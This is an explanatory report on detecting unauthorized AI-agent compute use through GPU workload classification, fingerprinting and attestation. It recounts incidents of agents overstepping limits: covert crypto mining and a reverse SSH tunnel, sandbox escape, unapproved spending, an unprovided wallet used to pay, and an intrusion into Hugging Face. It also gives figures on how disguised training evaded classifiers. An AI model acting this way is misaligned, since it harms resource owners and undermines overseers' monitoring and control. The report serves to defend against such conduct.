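# Workload Classification and Attestation as Checks on What an AI Agent Is Computing

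## Training, inference and the question of authorization

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies train and run large AI models on GPUs and similar chips, often tens of thousands in one data centre. A workload is a job running on such a chip, such as training a model, answering prompts, rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Workload classification means inferring the type of workload from measurements such as the chip's power draw or memory use, without reading the code or data.

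Researchers developed many of these methods for governments and cloud providers that want to know whether a company is training a very large model. A newer use is checking AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent with an account on a GPU cluster can start a training run, a second copy of a model or a mining program that nobody approved, and agents have already used computing power without permission. The verifier, the party that checks how the chips are used, may be the company's own security team, the cloud provider that rents out the chips, or an inspectorate acting under a law or treaty. What the verifier can learn from measurements depends on what a chip physically does during each kind of work.

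### The steps of training and inference

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large matrices of numbers called weights. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the layers to get the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. In the optimizer update, it uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Inference, which means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass.

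Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) counts the arithmetic for an *N* × *N* weight matrix *W*. Multiplying *W* by an input vector in the forward pass takes *N*² multiply-and-add operations. The backward pass takes two more products of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradient of *W*. Training therefore takes 3*N*² operations, compared with *N*² for inference. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same ratio as a rule of thumb, with two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

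*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this ratio a fundamental physical constraint on disguising training, because a developer can change when the energy is used but cannot avoid using the energy that training requires. ("Telemetry" here means the measurements a chip reports about itself.) The constraint applies per token, however, and a verifier who sees only power does not know how many tokens the chip processed. The factor of three alone therefore cannot distinguish a training run from a busy inference server.

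Training and inference also differ in memory use. According to Hugging Face, intermediate results build up in memory during training's forward pass, then are freed during the backward pass as gradients accumulate. The optimizer also keeps running averages for every weight, which stay in memory after the first step. In a common setup, the weights, gradients and averages together take about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H100. For inference, the same model needs 14 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes each, plus working space.

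The optimizer update may be the clearest mark of training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, recorded the current, and found that the update made training stand out more than any other phase. (A side channel is a physical trace of computation that someone can measure from outside the chip.) They expect the chip to spend most of the update moving numbers to and from memory, which makes its signal quieter than that of the heavy multiplication before and after it.

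Inference has two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode it generates the answer one token at a time. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the research institute imec, explains the difference by the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices and reuses each byte many times, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Because decode multiplies matrices by single vectors, it reuses almost nothing, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. In this respect prefill is more like training than decode is, so a verifier needs to study both phases to understand inference.

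### LoRA and reinforcement learning

Two common forms of training fit the three-step picture less neatly. One is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller body of data). *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. The model uses *W* + γ*BA* in place of *W*, where γ is a constant, *B* has *N* rows and *R* columns, and *A* has *R* rows and *N* columns. With *N* = 4,096 and *R* = 16, *W* holds about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that number. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

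The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. The forward pass remains, and the error still has to travel back through every frozen layer. LoRA skips only the gradient of *W* and instead computes gradients for *A* and *B*, which take much less arithmetic. Thinking Machines puts the total at 2*N*² + 6*NR*, slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning. LoRA still looks like training in its forward and backward passes, but its optimizer update writes far fewer values. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the smaller update leaves a shorter trace and makes detection harder.

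That is awkward for a verifier because LoRA also needs the fewest chips of any form of training. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even with *R* = 1.

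Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The model generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A checker or another model scores them, the trainer uses the scores to update the weights, and the updated model generates the next batch. Rollouts run on the same inference software that companies use to serve customers. In the survey's own measurements, they took 49% of the time in a training step on ordinary tasks and 58% on tasks with long chains of reasoning. Earlier studies it cites put the share between 70% and more than 90%.

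*ReFlow* (2026) describes recent designs that put generation and training on separate machines, while *CTRL* (2026) runs both on the same GPU. On separate machines, a GPU that only generates rollouts performs no backward pass. A verifier who measured only that GPU would correctly classify its work as inference, even though its output is used directly to update a model's weights elsewhere. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

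| Work | Forward pass | Backward pass | Optimizer update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training or fine-tuning | Yes | Gradients for every weight | Writes every weight |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Yes, with small matrices added | Gradients for the added matrices only | Writes the added matrices only |
| Reinforcement learning | In rollouts, and again in learning | In learning only | After each batch of scored attempts |
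| Inference | Yes, as prefill and decode | None | None |

### Kind, declaration and authorization

A verifier may want to know what kind of work a workload is, whether it is the job that the operator of the chips declared they would run, and whether someone with authority approved it.

Suppose a company keeps a model with 8 billion weights on a shared cluster. On Monday a manager approves a LoRA run of the model on eight GPUs, using 10 million tokens of customer-support transcripts. On Tuesday night, without approval, an agent with an account on the cluster starts another LoRA run of the model on the same GPUs, with the same settings but 10 million tokens that it chose itself. In both runs, the GPUs multiply matrices of the same shapes in the same order, and the optimizer updates come at the same intervals. A good classifier correctly labels both runs as training, so its output gives the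 security team no reason to look at Tuesday's run rather than Monday's.

The Monday and Tuesday runs differ in their data and in their approval. Rahman and Tajdari's method reads neither weights nor training data, which they count as an advantage because a cloud provider can monitor customers without seeing their secrets. That is right for their purpose, but here it means the method misses the difference in data, the only one of the two that the chip handled.

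Comparing the work with a declaration helps if the declaration is narrow. If the company had declared that on Tuesday the eight GPUs would only answer prompts, the agent's run would stand out. If it had declared "LoRA fine-tuning of this model" for the whole week, both runs would fit. And if the agent could file declarations itself, its unapproved run would match its own declaration. An approved test can also cause a mismatch if the engineer forgets to declare it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. The alarm starts an investigation, which may well find an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan.

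Whether a run is approved depends on who agreed to it, which data and purpose they agreed to, and when the approval expires. To link a chip reading to an approval, a verifier has to trace the job to an account, the account to a person or agent, and that person or agent to a recorded decision.

Sometimes a rule forbids a whole kind of work, and then classifying a workload is enough to show that it is unauthorized. If a company has approved a cluster only for inference, for example, any training on it is unapproved. Treaty proposals would often restrict large training runs but not inference, which explains why Rahman and Tajdari treat "is this GPU being used for training?" as the fundamental question for governance. The question is much less useful on a cluster where staff and agents run approved training every day. Even on the inference-only cluster, classification would miss an agent running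 inference on an unapproved copy of a model.

The two settings also differ in size. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. By the rules of thumb above, Tuesday's LoRA run takes about 3 × 10¹⁷, some 300 million times fewer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers set aside the vast majority of workloads and examine the few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model. That filter makes sense for the paper's aim, but it would never flag Tuesday's run.

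### Classification, fingerprints, signature checks and attestation

Classification sorts workloads by kind. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider can do this crudely from billing data alone, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of connected accelerators is probably training something large. Finer methods apply fixed thresholds to technical measurements or use a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples. Heim and colleagues distinguish classification from three other tasks: verifying a customer's identity, estimating how much computation a job used, and checking its code or data in detail. In 2024 they judged that providers could probably do the first two but could not do the third without direct access to what customers keep confidential.

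A fingerprint is a characteristic trace that a workload leaves in measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp use the word for the trace left by the optimizer update. Fingerprinting means recognizing work by such traces. A trace common to all training shows the kind of work, while a trace specific to one job can show whether that job is the one somebody declared.

A signature check tests whether a chip's activity matches declared work. The verifier first records the chip's activity while it does permitted work, then monitors the chip and flags whatever departs from the recordings. In Kimpson's version, the detector learns only from permitted work, so the verifier can build it without examples of hidden training. However, an alarm indicates only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. In his experiments, the check flagged undeclared non-AI work as well as training. It also flagged a training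 run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged.

In attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of the firmware and software that were loaded, and a verifier compares the report with what it expected. Heim and colleagues describe a customer as the attester and a cloud provider or regulator as the verifier. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel include one. A customer might use attestation to prove that it ran a certain safety test, or left out a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such uses in production.

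Attestation therefore mainly shows whether the software on the machine is the declared software. A verifier can come closer to checking authorization by accepting only programs on an approved list, but an approved training program can still process unapproved data. In the example, Tuesday's run could load exactly the same software as Monday's.

Heim and colleagues suggest combining several of these methods. A provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration of what the customer intends to run, tests the declaration with automatic classification, and follows up manually where the result is uncertain. Most of the information about authorization comes from the identity check and the declaration.

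### Who may try to deceive the verifier

One of the two adversaries Rahman and Tajdari consider is a tenant who rents time on someone else's machine. The tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware, the host operating system, or the software that divides the machine among customers. It can change how its job behaves but not what the provider's instruments report about the job.

An operator owns or runs the hardware and controls all of its software. It can do everything a tenant can, and it can also falsify the chip's reports, for instance by replaying old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against an operator only if some hardware feature stops it from switching off, altering or faking the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson avoid that assumption by measuring the current with a probe that belongs to the verifier. Their methods instead require physical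 access to the machine and a probe that the operator cannot touch.

None of these three studies tests an AI agent as the adversary. An agent would usually start with what a tenant has, which is an account, a quota of GPU time and permission to run programs. It may gain more access if its employer gives it administrator rights to maintain the cluster, or if it exploits a security flaw. Once it controls the host's software, any reading that passes through that software is suspect, as it would be with a dishonest operator. Unlike an operator, however, the agent is working against the company that owns the machines, which can attach probes, lock firmware and keep approval records on systems the agent cannot reach. The agent may also have an advantage over an ordinary tenant, because an agent that writes its employer's code might be able to read the monitor's code as well.

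### Measuring errors

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of targeted workloads that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted workloads that it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each workload a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that does not want to accuse its customers.

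A single accuracy figure can mislead when the targeted work is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs on a cluster meant for inference were hidden training, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. On undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. A monitor with those rates on this cluster would catch about 10 training jobs per 10,000 and wrongly flag about 306 others, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. In the study, 97% of flags were correct, but well over half of the recorded runs were training.

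The practical effect of an error rate also depends on the unit being judged, which in several studies is a short stretch of a recording, called a window. A monitor that judges one GPU every five seconds makes 17,280 judgements a day, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 173 false flags per GPU per day, unless the verifier waits for several flags in a row before acting. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

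Both rates also depend on how closely the test resembles the classifier's training data. A held-out test uses a workload, chip or evasion strategy that was absent from that data, and the result can depend heavily on which one is held out. When Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU types in turn, accuracy on the unseen type stayed above 99%. When they held out disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp compared two held-out tests on the hardest of their four disguises, a form of LoRA. A detector trained on the disguise but not the model caught 86–100% of the runs, and one trained on the model but not the disguise caught 48–88%. Adding a rule aimed at the optimizer update raised the lower range to 98–100%.

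Held-out tests also need to cover permitted work, because a cluster's legitimate workloads change from month to month. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings of permitted work, the signature check flagged every prefill window.

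## Agents that used computing power without permission

In December 2025 a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a technical report on a new coding agent called ROME. In a section on safety data, the team wrote that the agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. This is the published incident most directly relevant to checking GPU workloads, but the evidence that the agent acted unprompted is weaker than the press coverage suggests.

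### What the ROME team saw

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes both the agent, ROME, and the software that trained it. ROME is fairly small, with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. For each task, a program called ROCK started a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could run commands, edit files and test code. A second program, ROLL, generated the model's attempts on GPUs and used the scores to update its weights. ROCK was also responsible for limiting which network addresses each sandbox could reach.

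The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some was consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed that someone had misconfigured the network controls or that an intruder had got in. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team saw the agent start the tool calls that led to the traffic.

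In what the team called the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network makes the connection, which can let someone outside get past a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic. The mining took GPU capacity away from training and raised the team's costs. No prompt had asked for a tunnel or for mining, and the tasks required neither.

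The team responded mainly with new training data. It built a system that planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, and produced examples of the agent completing these tasks safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

The team described the incident in only two paragraphs. It did not report how many GPUs were used for mining, for how long, how much they earned or who received the money. It published no transcripts or commands, and did not explain how it ruled out an outside intruder. It did not specify whether the GPUs belonged to the sandboxes or to ROLL. The agent could have mined on a sandbox's GPU using only the access it had been given, but it would have had to get out of the sandbox to reach the GPUs that ROLL used. The team's remark that the mining diverted compute "away from training"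 suggests that the GPUs were ROLL's, but does not prove it.

Later coverage did not fill these gaps. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the incident drew wide attention only in March 2026, when the founder of another AI company posted the passage on X. Neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, immediately answered The Block's questions. An OECD database also has an entry on the incident, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no evidence, and all three accounts rest on the same two paragraphs.

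### Whether the agent acted on its own

*sfv's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether ROME had tried to copy itself out of the company's control. A commenter doubted that the agent itself had opened the tunnel and started mining, and suggested that it might have installed a malicious software package that did both. The commenter pointed out that a reverse tunnel is nearly useless to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to get in.

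This is a serious objection, because the team's main evidence fits both explanations. Installing a package is a tool call, so if the package was malicious, the bad traffic would still coincide with episodes in which the agent ran code, and the logs would still show the agent taking the step that triggered it. The irregular recurrence also fits both explanations. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories and stored the sandbox images in a central registry. If one of those images contained a compromised package, the violations would return whenever a task used that image.

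However, the team saw the full logs, unlike its critics. It wrote that the agent "proactively" initiated the steps and "established and used" the tunnel, which would be an odd way to describe a package that did so by itself. The team also knew about this kind of risk by the time it wrote its safety tests, because it planted malicious files and vulnerable software packages in the code for them. The commands the agent ran would probably resolve the question. If they included the address of a mining pool, that would be strong evidence against the commenter's explanation, while a routine installation alone would support it.

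Even if the agent did start the mining, its reason is unclear. The team called the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The Block took this to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. This reading is possible and matches an old prediction in AI safety that capable systems will seek resources whatever their final goal. But the team reported no reasoning by the agent that supports it, and no sign that mining improved the agent's scores. Mining on GPUs that were already training the model would, if anything, have slowed the training. A model that has read a great deal about servers and mining might also try such commands at random while exploring its tools.

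### What a workload monitor could have added

Mining is easier for a workload monitor to catch than most unapproved work. In the common form of mining, computers feed one guess after another into a fixed mathematical function, and the first to produce an output that meets a target is paid in new coins. This work has no forward pass, backward pass or optimizer update. It is also never part of training a coding agent, so a verifier who recognizes it knows something is wrong without checking approval records. Kimpson's signature check, which flagged undeclared non-AI work as well as training, suits this kind of case.

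Long before anyone suspected an AI agent of covert mining, researchers were detecting it in cases where criminals planted mining software on other people's machines and ran it at the owners' expense. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal et al., 2019) used hardware performance counters, which are built into a processor and count events such as completed instructions and cache misses. A mining program repeats the same calculation, so it leaves a steady pattern in these counts. The researchers trained a classifier on the patterns and tested it on two processors, using the currencies mined by the ten largest mining pools. They reported near-perfect classification from samples as short as five seconds. *MagTracer* (2023) instead looked for mining in the magnetic field that leaks from a GPU, which can be measured without relying on readings that pass through the host's software.

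These results make it plausible that a monitor would have noticed the mining, but ROME's cluster would have been harder to monitor than a personal computer. The team designed ROLL to switch GPUs between generating attempts and updating weights, so a single GPU could alternate between inference and training. Some GPUs also sat underused while the slowest attempts finished. A monitor would need recordings of all these permitted states to avoid false alarms like those in Kimpson's experiment when he left out prefill.

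The firewall raised the alarm without any such monitor, but the team then had difficulty finding the cause. GPU readings could have confirmed the mining, which the network traffic only suggested, and supplied the missing figures for how many GPUs were used and for how many hours. They would also have raised an alarm if the firewall had missed the traffic. They would not have revealed the tunnel or the probing of the internal network, which need hardly any GPU time. They also could not have shown whether the agent or a malicious package started the mining, since the GPUs would do the same work in either case. The team used the agent's activity logs to connect it to the mining.

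In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported on agents that criminals direct to hijack machines. These agents do what their users want, and the victims are the owners of the hijacked machines. A mining detector could help those owners too, but these cases are not evidence that agents take computing power unprompted.

### Other incidents involving compute

The evaluation organization METR keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The list had 44 cases by June 2026. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do, and took 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the documents a company publishes about a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. The list does not draw on ROME's technical report. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent went beyond its task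 and took some step to hide what it was doing.

METR marks the incidents that came close in severity to what a minimal "rogue deployment" would require. In a rogue deployment, agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. This takes computing power, so a workload monitor might catch it. METR judged that keeping a rogue deployment running despite a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities the agents had shown. It also found that no agent in the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Both judgements depend on what companies chose to disclose, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

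OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that noticed a resource it had been using was gone. The model then connected to other running CPU pods (isolated groups of programs on a shared cluster) that belonged to the same employee, and tried without success to enter pods that belonged to others. OpenAI wrote that the model had no "good reason" to do so. The paper explained why OpenAI had paused internal use of the model, which was built to work alone for long periods. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a new monitor and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed, including those involving the pods, to be of low severity.

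This is weaker evidence than the ROME case. The pods ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, so even a perfectly accurate GPU monitor would have detected nothing. OpenAI also did not report that the model started any substantial job on them.

In another incident from the same post, the model had permission for its computing but not for where it published the results. OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions ask for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Measurements of the GPUs would have shown training, which OpenAI had approved.

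An agent can also get computing power by spending someone else's money. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a session of the coding agent Codex that ran out of its subscription quota in July 2026. The agent's working folder also held a key to OpenAI's paid service, which the user kept there for another program. By the user's account, the agent wrote its own program to continue through the paid service and ran up $453 in one day. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is accurate, the unapproved work was inference on OpenAI's own GPUs, where it would look like any other paying customer's, so a spending limit on the key would have been more useful than a classifier.

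In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that on June 26 a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made a payment from it to complete a task. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The account does not suggest that the model was buying computing power, though an agent with access to a wallet could in principle rent some. More important for a verifier, OpenAI did not discover the payment until September, and most of the 19 incidents it had disclosed by mid-October had also gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

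The most serious recorded incident involving other people's machines also took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an agent first took over a sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the wider attack. The sandbox's computing power belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, so a monitor on OpenAI's GPUs could not have measured the agent's work there. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, agents also obtained administrator-level access, so a verifier cannot assume that an agent that starts with a tenant's powers will stay limited to them.

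## Classifying work from a GPU's built-in readings

A GPU measures its own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity, and software on the machine can read these measurements at any time. On NVIDIA chips, programs do this through a free library called NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library). Computing centres have long collected these readings to see whether their chips are busy. If the readings also show what kind of work a chip is doing, a company can check how agents use its cluster without buying equipment or looking at anyone's data.

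In a study presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, Rahman and Tajdari appear to have tested this idea more thoroughly than anyone before them. Earlier researchers had mostly studied users with nothing to hide, whereas Rahman and Tajdari spent much of their effort on training that they themselves had disguised.

### Earlier classifiers

The readings are cruder than their names suggest. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues) describes how Indiana University collects NVML data from its clusters, and points out that "GPU utilization" measures the percentage of time the GPU was active in any way, not how much of the chip was working. A program that keeps a small part of the chip constantly busy can therefore show 100% utilization, so a classifier has to combine utilization with other readings.

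Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used seven GPU readings, recorded for 60 seconds, to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training. They ran 3,430 jobs on a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Their best classifier was right 93.02% of the time on recordings from the middle of a job. The best result on the first minute was about 83%, perhaps because jobs load and prepare data in much the same way whatever network they train. Heim and colleagues note that later classifiers built on the same data reached 95% across ten families of network.

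These figures may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings, and some recordings of a job may have been used to fit the classifier and others to test it. More important, every job in the collection was AI training. The study showed that a few coarse readings are enough to tell one network from another, but it could not show whether they separate training from inference, or AI from other work.

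Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues and Weakley and colleagues as evidence that a verifier can distinguish AI from other computing when nobody is disguising the work, but neither paper tested this. In the Indiana team's study, a panel of experts sorted 645 applications into AI and non-AI work by looking at the applications and at descriptions of the users' projects, and put 53% in the AI group. The team didn't build a classifier from the GPU readings, so it had no accuracy to report.

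*Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2019) provides better support. It describes a classifier that distinguished "illicit" from "authorized" work on four generations of GPU with more than 95% accuracy. Illicit work meant malicious programs and programs that outsiders run for profit on someone else's supercomputer. Like covert mining, these programs can be identified by the kind of work alone.

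Hardware performance counters give more detailed measurements, but collecting them can slow the work greatly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reads these counters separately for each small program that the chip runs. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters, identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. Wave collects the counters with Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging rather than for continuous monitoring.

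Wave also has a different purpose. According to its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, it checks whether a language model is at least as large, or at most as large, as someone has claimed. A customer could use the minimum-size check to make sure that a cloud provider had not substituted a smaller, cheaper model for the one the customer was paying for. In the tests, the claimed size was 25% below or above the real one. The accuracy figures for Wave and for a classifier of training are therefore not comparable, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. The difference in overhead still matters, because a verifier could use Wave for occasional spot checks but could hardly leave it running on a working cluster.

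### How Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari wanted a method that a data centre could run all the time, so they used only readings that NVML supplies without measurably slowing the job. Once a second, they recorded nine of them:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory
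- the rates at which data left and entered the GPU over its connection to the rest of the computer

They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models, and 185 were neither, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs averaged five minutes each and took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

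The classifier judges each recording in short, overlapping windows. For the main results, the researchers used 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds, and reduced each one to 166 numbers, called features. Most features are simple statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each reading. Others describe how the readings change over time. For example, autocorrelation measures how closely a reading resembles itself some seconds earlier, so it is high when the work repeats in a regular cycle.

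The researchers then fitted a random forest of 400 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, that ends in a label. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their results into an estimated probability that the window contains training. Another tree-based method did almost as well, but logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8%. This suggests that the features are most informative in combination.

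The classifier needs patterns over time because arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, is not enough to identify training. In a further experiment, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range typical of training. A rule based on intensity alone would have labelled all 101 as training. Many of these were prefill or image classification with large batches.

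The features that help most with this problem describe how activity repeats and how memory use changes. Training repeats the same cycle of passes and updates, and its memory use typically climbs at the start and then levels off. Inference more often has idle periods and sudden changes in activity as requests come and go. The researchers therefore included features that measure regular repetition in the power draw, how closely power and memory use move together, total energy, idle time, and how quickly memory use levels off. In the version they propose for practical use, one forest first classifies the work as AI or non-AI. A second forest then separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power or memory, so that it does not mistake the characteristics of a particular chip for signs of training.

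Some of these features may work better in five-minute experiments than on a real cluster. For example, memory use in the first 30 seconds is useful only if the monitor was already running when the job began. In a run that lasts for weeks, almost every window comes long after those first 30 seconds.

### Accuracy on known and unknown chips

Across all nine GPU models, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-positive rate given earlier. Window length made little difference; with five seconds of data, accuracy was still 98.15%.

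Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised work, but the figures come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. That makes the detection rate more impressive, but it measures performance on disguises that the classifier had largely seen before. The researchers kept all windows from each run together when they split the data into training and test sets, but different runs of the same disguise could be in both sets.

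For undisguised runs, the researchers report 100% accuracy when the classifier has data from all nine GPU models, which would mean no false alarms. If that result and the 3.06% false alarm rate are both right, the false alarms may come from teaching the classifier to recognize disguises. A classifier that has learned that training can resemble inference will sometimes mistake inference for training. The paper does not break the false alarms down by type of work, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

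The classifier carried over well to new hardware. When fitted on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it scored 100% in eight of the nine cases and 99.80% on the B200. This accuracy depended on fitting it to several models. A classifier fitted on one data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one fitted on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A company with several kinds of GPU could therefore probably add a new model without collecting recordings from it first. But all nine models came from NVIDIA, so the result does not extend to Google's or Huawei's chips.

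New software may cause more trouble than new hardware. The researchers' classifier for undisguised work averaged 97.6% accuracy on workloads held out of training one at a time. Their dataset lacks some common kinds of permitted work. They name data processing and inference servers with many simultaneous users as gaps, and they list no reinforcement learning among their training runs. They also did not test jobs that span more than one machine. A false-positive rate measured on 537 inference and non-AI runs is at best a rough guide to the rate on a cluster that does all of these things.

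These results also depend on the readings being genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator can fake or replay them, and Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assumes that current GPUs offer little telemetry a verifier can trust. The readings seem accurate when nobody tampers with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings on a desktop computer with those of a household smart plug and found that, for ordinary workloads, each extra watt NVML reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

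### Five rounds of disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier could detect disguised training. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how often it still detected the training, and then retrained it with the new examples. The five rounds produced 20 families of disguises.

In the last round, the evader had white-box access, which means the evader could examine the internal workings of the previous round's classifier. In a black-box test, an evader can at most observe a classifier's outputs.

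After each retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. A real evader may use one that is not in its training data, so the researchers also left out each family in turn, retrained the classifier on the other families from the same and earlier rounds, and tested it on the family they had left out.

| Round | Main kind of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining, with the tested family left out |
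|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier kinds | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

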